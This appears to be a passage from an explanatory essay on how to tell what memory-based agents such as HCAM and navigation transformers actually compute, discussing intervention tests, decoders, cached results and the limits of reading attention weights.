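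The difference can also shrink because the intervention disrupts the agent. If it falls from 2 to 0 after the researcher swaps the names, the agent no longer prefers either direction, which could be a sign of damage. If it falls from 2 to −2, the agent now prefers the teddy bear as strongly as it previously preferred the football. The researcher should repeat the measurement with the objects' positions swapped, in case the altered agent just tends to turn right.

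## What would remain unknown about the agent's reasoning?

Suppose a researcher runs the replacement test by swapping two names in learn 1, and the agent, when asked for a dax, lifts the teddy bear. This would show that the agent uses the memory it attends to. But several different procedures could lead from that memory to that choice with similar attention weights on the chunk.

### Four ways to find the dax

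The obvious procedure is for the agent to look up the word "dax" in its memory. It retrieves the moment when it received that word, finds that it was looking at a football, and searches the room for one. It could instead match by sight, starting with the objects in view and retrieving their stored names.

The agent could also identify the right object by elimination. If it retrieves that the teddy bear is the blicket and the vase has the third name, it can infer that the football is the dax. Test 4 requires exact pairings, but an agent that uses elimination doesn't need to retrieve the pairing for the name in the instruction.

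The agent may instead read a result it computed earlier. If the agent also had to lift the dax in test 1, it has already worked out which object that is, and its memory may contain the answer as well as the evidence.

Exchanging the names does not separate lookup, matching by sight and elimination, because all three then lead to the teddy bear. A more selective change would help, such as recording learn 1 again so that the agent never visits the football, or visits only the football. Some ordinary episodes probably have such gaps, so these memories should not be too unfamiliar to the agent. The table gives the predictions for an agent that uses only one procedure.

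| Procedure | No naming of the football | Only the naming of the football |
|---|---|---|
| Looks up the word | Guesses | Succeeds |
| Matches objects by sight | Guesses | Succeeds |
| Eliminates alternatives | Succeeds | Guesses |
| Reads a result stored in a later chunk | Succeeds | Succeeds |

A real agent may well combine them, and then its success rate says little about how good each one is. Suppose the agent remembers each of the three names with probability p, independently of the others. If it only looks up the requested word and otherwise guesses, it succeeds with probability

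p + (1 − p) / 3

To reach 93%, p has to be about 0.90. If it also rules out any object whose name it remembers before guessing, the probability becomes

p + (1 − p) · [p + (1 − p)² / 3]

and a p of 0.72 is enough. The same score could therefore come from an agent with good recall or from one with mediocre recall that makes good use of what it has. The reverse also happens, as in the language-model agents that attended to the right passage and still took the wrong action.

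### A transformer that navigates without tracing a path

Research on navigation provides direct evidence for stored results, a possibility that may sound far-fetched for a game with three objects. In *From Memories to Maps*, Ching Fang and Kanaka Rajan trained a three-layer transformer to navigate gridworlds and tree-shaped mazes that it had never encountered. Its memory consists of transitions, each of which records the agent's starting location, action, resulting location and reward. Given these transitions and its current location, the transformer has to choose the next action.

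One would expect the agent to plan a path by chaining transitions from its current location to the goal. If it does, the transitions along the way should affect its choice. Fang and Rajan tested this in three ways.

They first calculated gradient attributions in 50 environments. These estimate how much a slight change to each stored item would change the chosen action. The states between the current location and the goal did not have the importance that a search along the path would give them.

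Masking attention to the states along the path at each layer did not do the damage one would expect if the transformer were tracing the path as it decided.

In the last test, the agent still chose well when the final layer could attend only to tokens that involved the current state. A token is one item in the transformer's input, here one transition. This result is the most informative because a plain record of a transition at the current junction does not show which way the goal lies. Suppose a maze's entrance A leads to B and C, B leads to D and E, and the goal is at D. An agent at A has the memories "left from A leads to B" and "right from A leads to C", neither of which mentions D. If these two memories are enough, they must contain something that the agent did not observe when it took those steps.

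Fang and Rajan trained decoders, small models that try to predict a given quantity from a network's activations. Using 60 environments, they decoded four quantities from the memory tokens.

| Environment | Decoded quantity | How it could help |
|---|---|---|
| Tree maze | Whether the location is on the main path to the goal | Shows whether to continue or turn back |
| Tree maze | The inverse action, which undoes the stored step | Leads back towards the entrance |
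| Gridworld | Position | Places the memory on a map |
| Gridworld | Angle to the goal | Shows which way to move |

An agent that has the quantities for the tree maze doesn't need to search. If it is at C, which is not on the path A–B–D, it returns to A by undoing the step that led there. At A, it takes the tagged branch. In an open grid, the agent can pick the move that points most directly towards the goal.

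The memory of the step from A to B can carry the tag only if the network has combined it with the memory of the step from B to D and the reward at D. Fang and Rajan concluded that the memory tokens hold intermediate results cached for later use, and that the transformer does not plan a path when it decides.

### How far does this finding reach?

The decoding alone would be weak evidence, since a network can contain information it does not use. For instance, *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that language models preserve information about correct continuations they did not choose. The test on the final layer makes the case much stronger, because the memories at the current location had to supply the direction somehow, but it does not prove that the final layer reads the decoded tag. Replacing a memory token with its counterpart from the same maze with a different goal would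 test that more directly.

Fang and Rajan note that they analysed only the best of five trained networks, so the others may work differently. They also note that they trained the network by supervised learning, with the correct action as the target, rather than by trial and error. They leave open the possibility that planning appears in other settings.

Their definition of decision time matters most. It covers only the computation at the token for the current location, so the agent may still search among the memory tokens. Tagging the path from the goal back to the entrance is arguably a kind of planning done elsewhere in the network, so the finding is more about where planning happens than whether it does.

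Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, trained a transformer to estimate future reward. It learned to carry out temporal-difference learning within a single pass through its layers, correcting the estimate for one state by using the reward received and the estimate for the next state. Fang and Rajan found no standard value-based method of this kind in their network. The difference may be due to the training task, since they trained their network to choose actions rather than estimate future reward.

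Good performance does not show which method an agent uses either. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) used the same general training framework as Fang and Rajan on bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards. In theory, an ideal network trained this way performs Thompson sampling, which keeps a probability distribution over the possible average rewards, draws one set of values from it, and picks the option with the highest value.

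Chen and colleagues derived two properties that any such method must have, whatever happens inside the network. First, the choice probabilities depend only on a summary of the evidence, so in a simple bandit the order of past rewards should make no difference. Second, if the network generates future actions and rewards from its own predictions, its current probability of choosing an option must equal the average of its later probabilities. The networks violated both properties, even when their performance closely tracked Thompson sampling. Variants built to ignore the order of the evidence still failed.

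The same approach could narrow the list for the dax. If the agent looks up one pairing, its choices should not depend on whether it met the football first or last. One could test this by recording learn 1 in different orders and comparing the agent's choices. If they differed, one would have to check whether the new order had simply moved a naming into another chunk.

### Memories that attend to one another

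Ritter, Faulkner and colleagues (2020), in *Rapid Task-Solving in Novel Environments*, designed an agent in which the memories interact before the agent's location enters the calculation. They call its memory system an Episodic Planning Network. At each step it does the following:

1. It adds the current goal to every stored transition.
2. The transitions attend to one another several times, with the same parameters each time.
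3. It adds the current state to each of the resulting vectors and passes each one through a small network.
4. It takes the largest value of each feature across all the vectors and passes the result to the part that chooses actions.

Ritter and colleagues hoped the second stage would learn something like a map of distances to the goal. The agent would then only need to find its place on the map.

An agent with an episodic memory and a planning stage learned by reinforcement learning to navigate neighbourhoods made from Google Street View images, with a new neighbourhood in each episode. In a city not seen in training, it reached 28.7 goals per episode. Agents with an episodic memory but no such planning stage, including MERLIN, reached at most 14.5.

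Ritter and colleagues tested what the second stage computes by freezing the trained network and replacing its action-choosing part with a decoder for the distance between a random state and a random goal. They did this after one to six rounds of attention. The decoder became accurate at longer distances with more rounds, and the accurate region spread outwards from the goal in an example neighbourhood. The improvement continued beyond the four rounds used in training. They describe this as similar to value iteration, a textbook planning method that repeatedly updates each state's value from the values of its neighbours.

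In this agent, a high attention weight from the memory of one street corner to the memory of the next may mean that the network is working out a distance rather than retrieving a relevant experience. The network computes these weights before it receives the agent's current state. At the stage where the state enters, it takes a maximum instead of using attention, so there are no weights to show which memory the agent used when it acted.

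The network also differs from the one in *From Memories to Maps* in that it stores the original transitions and reprocesses them at every step, so its results are temporary. This difference matters for HCAM.

Lampinen and colleagues tested HCAM on the same navigation task, where it earned an average reward of 26.8 over two training runs. Since the Episodic Planning Network comes close to the shortest routes, they reason that HCAM "must be planning close to optimally" too. That holds if planning means, as Ritter and colleagues use the word, choosing actions by predicting events the agent has not yet experienced. But we cannot tell from the score whether HCAM searches for a path, works out distances or reads results it stored earlier.

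### What an HCAM chunk may contain

What follows about HCAM's chunks is an inference from the architecture. Lampinen and colleagues did not examine what the chunks contain.

Each of HCAM's layers stores its own inputs, and only the first layer's chunks are fairly plain records. The input to the second layer is roughly

layer 1 input + what layer 1 took from recent steps + what it read from memory + the result of its feed-forward network

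The second layer stores this sum, and higher layers store sums that have passed through more reads. In these layers, a chunk from test 1 may therefore encode the football the agent saw, the names it recalled while looking, and perhaps its conclusion about which object to lift. When the agent attends to that chunk in test 4, it may be retrieving an event, information it had recalled from another event, or a conclusion it had already reached.

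The chunk in the 2021 analysis is at least a partial exception. It covers the first 16 steps of the super-episode, when the external memory was still empty, so no earlier read can have shaped it. It is probably the plainest record in the memory. But the upper layers had already combined information from those steps through local attention, and the chunk may contain pairings that the agent had worked out by then.

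It is unlikely to contain the answer to test 4, because during learn 1 the agent had no information about which word would come up. But in the tree mazes, the stored transitions include the reward, so the network can prepare for the goal.

HCAM also has a weaker training incentive to cache results. In an ordinary transformer, an error in the final choice can change how the network processes its memory tokens, so training can directly favour useful tags. HCAM blocks this error signal at the external memory. Its layers can still learn, through local attention, to prepare information for use a few steps later, and that information is also stored in the chunks. Stored results in HCAM would then be a by-product of short-range learning, and nobody has measured whether they are common or important.

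One could get a first answer by training a separate decoder for each layer to predict from the chunks in distract 1 which object was the dax. Those chunks cover a room with a train, a robot and a rocket, where the agent gets no new evidence about the dax. The first layer's decoder should do no better than chance, so that layer serves as a control. Success in a higher layer would mean that the chunk carries information from before its own 16 steps.

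### What a decoder can miss

Even if the decoder failed, the information might still be there. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) examines how far one can understand a system from its internal activations. The paper does not deal with attention weights, but it bears directly on any attempt to read a chunk's contents.

Its main example is a small network that learned to classify two features of the same input. A weighted sum of the inputs is enough to compute the easy feature, while the hard one is highly nonlinear. The network classified both perfectly on new data, but in the layer just before the output, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the activations and the hard one only about 5%.

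Many common methods treat variance as a sign of importance. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which activations vary most, showed clear clusters for the easy feature but little trace of the hard one, even though the network computes both.

This is partly because networks tend to learn easy features first, and features learned first account for more of the variance. Training the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. A nonlinear feature can also take several forms that no linear map can convert into each other, which spreads its variance over more dimensions.

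In an HCAM chunk, the colour of the football might be an easy feature and the conclusion "this is the one to lift" a hard one. An analysis would then tend to find the colour and miss the conclusion, even if the agent relied on both. This is a guess, since the experiments used much simpler networks and tasks, although the paper reports similar biases in transformers.

*Representation biases* also discusses homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. Each intermediate result is correct but unreadable without the key, so a system can compute with information that no simple decoder would find. Such calculations are usually too slow to be practical, and the paper suggests that similar constraints may lead learned networks to use simpler formats. There is no reason to think that HCAM does anything so extreme.

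Interventions help, but they leave some of the agent's reasoning unknown. Researchers usually choose what to change with the same biased methods, so they may confirm one cause and never test the others. A strong intervention can also mask a weaker cause that normally contributes. If the altered chunk from learn 1 signals very clearly that the dax is the teddy bear, the agent may follow it even though it normally relies partly on elimination or on a later memory. The replacement test therefore shows that the chunk can determine the choice, but finding out what the agent does without interference would also require the weaker tests, in which one name or one chunk is missing.

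### "Intelligently" and "mental time travel"

The 2021 paper describes the agent's attention in psychological terms, and these terms suggest more about its reasoning than the measurements do.

Lampinen and colleagues call the agent's attention "query-dependent" and write that the agent distributes it "intelligently". The first description is better supported. "Intelligently" could simply mean that the weight tends to go where it is useful, but it could also suggest that the agent works out which memory it needs, which the data do not support. Attention can be query-dependent without such reasoning, as a search engine's results are. If the query from "dax" resembles a stored vector that contains "dax", one dot product and a softmax will raise the weight on that memory.

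The evidence for the stronger meaning would be better if the agent attended to a memory that it needs for an inference but that does not resemble the query. Lampinen and colleagues used a suitable task, Paired Associative Inference, but did not report attention for it. In this task, a network receives pairs of images such as A–B and B–C and has to infer that A belongs with C. An HCAM network trained by supervised learning chose correctly 97.5% of the time.

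If the query contains A but not C, it does not directly match the pair B–C. The first layer would have to read A–B and add B to the query before a later layer could find B–C. This shift between layers would be visible in the attention weights. All four layers in this version read the same set of embedded images, so the memory could not contain results from earlier reads, and the experiment would avoid the main difficulty with the chunks in the word-learning agent.

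"Mental time travel" comes from research on human memory, and Lampinen and colleagues cite the psychologist Endel Tulving's 1985 article "Memory and Consciousness". They explain it as the ability to return to a past event and relive it in sequence, without attending to everything that has happened since. For their purposes, it matters that recall is sparse, covering only a few stretches of the past, and detailed, recovering a lot from each one.

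HCAM's recall is both detailed and sparse to some degree. It is detailed because the agent can attend to single steps within a chunk, and its sparsity depends on k, the number of chunks each layer reads at each step. Some agents learned the dance task with k set to 1, which fits the metaphor well. The word-learning agent could read 16 chunks at once, which was often most of its memory. Lampinen and colleagues compare this to a proposal that human recall is also spread over several past events.

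The published attention weights are for whole chunks, so they cannot show whether the word-learning agent recovered a sequence, a single moment or just one pairing of a word and an object. Each attention head returns one weighted sum of the steps in a chunk, so it does not replay them one after another. The agent might still use their order. The dance task suggests that it can, because no single step is enough to tell the dances apart.

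In psychology, "mental time travel" also implies a conscious sense of having been there, and it often includes imagining the future. The experiments test for neither, and the 2021 paper does not say that the agent has them.
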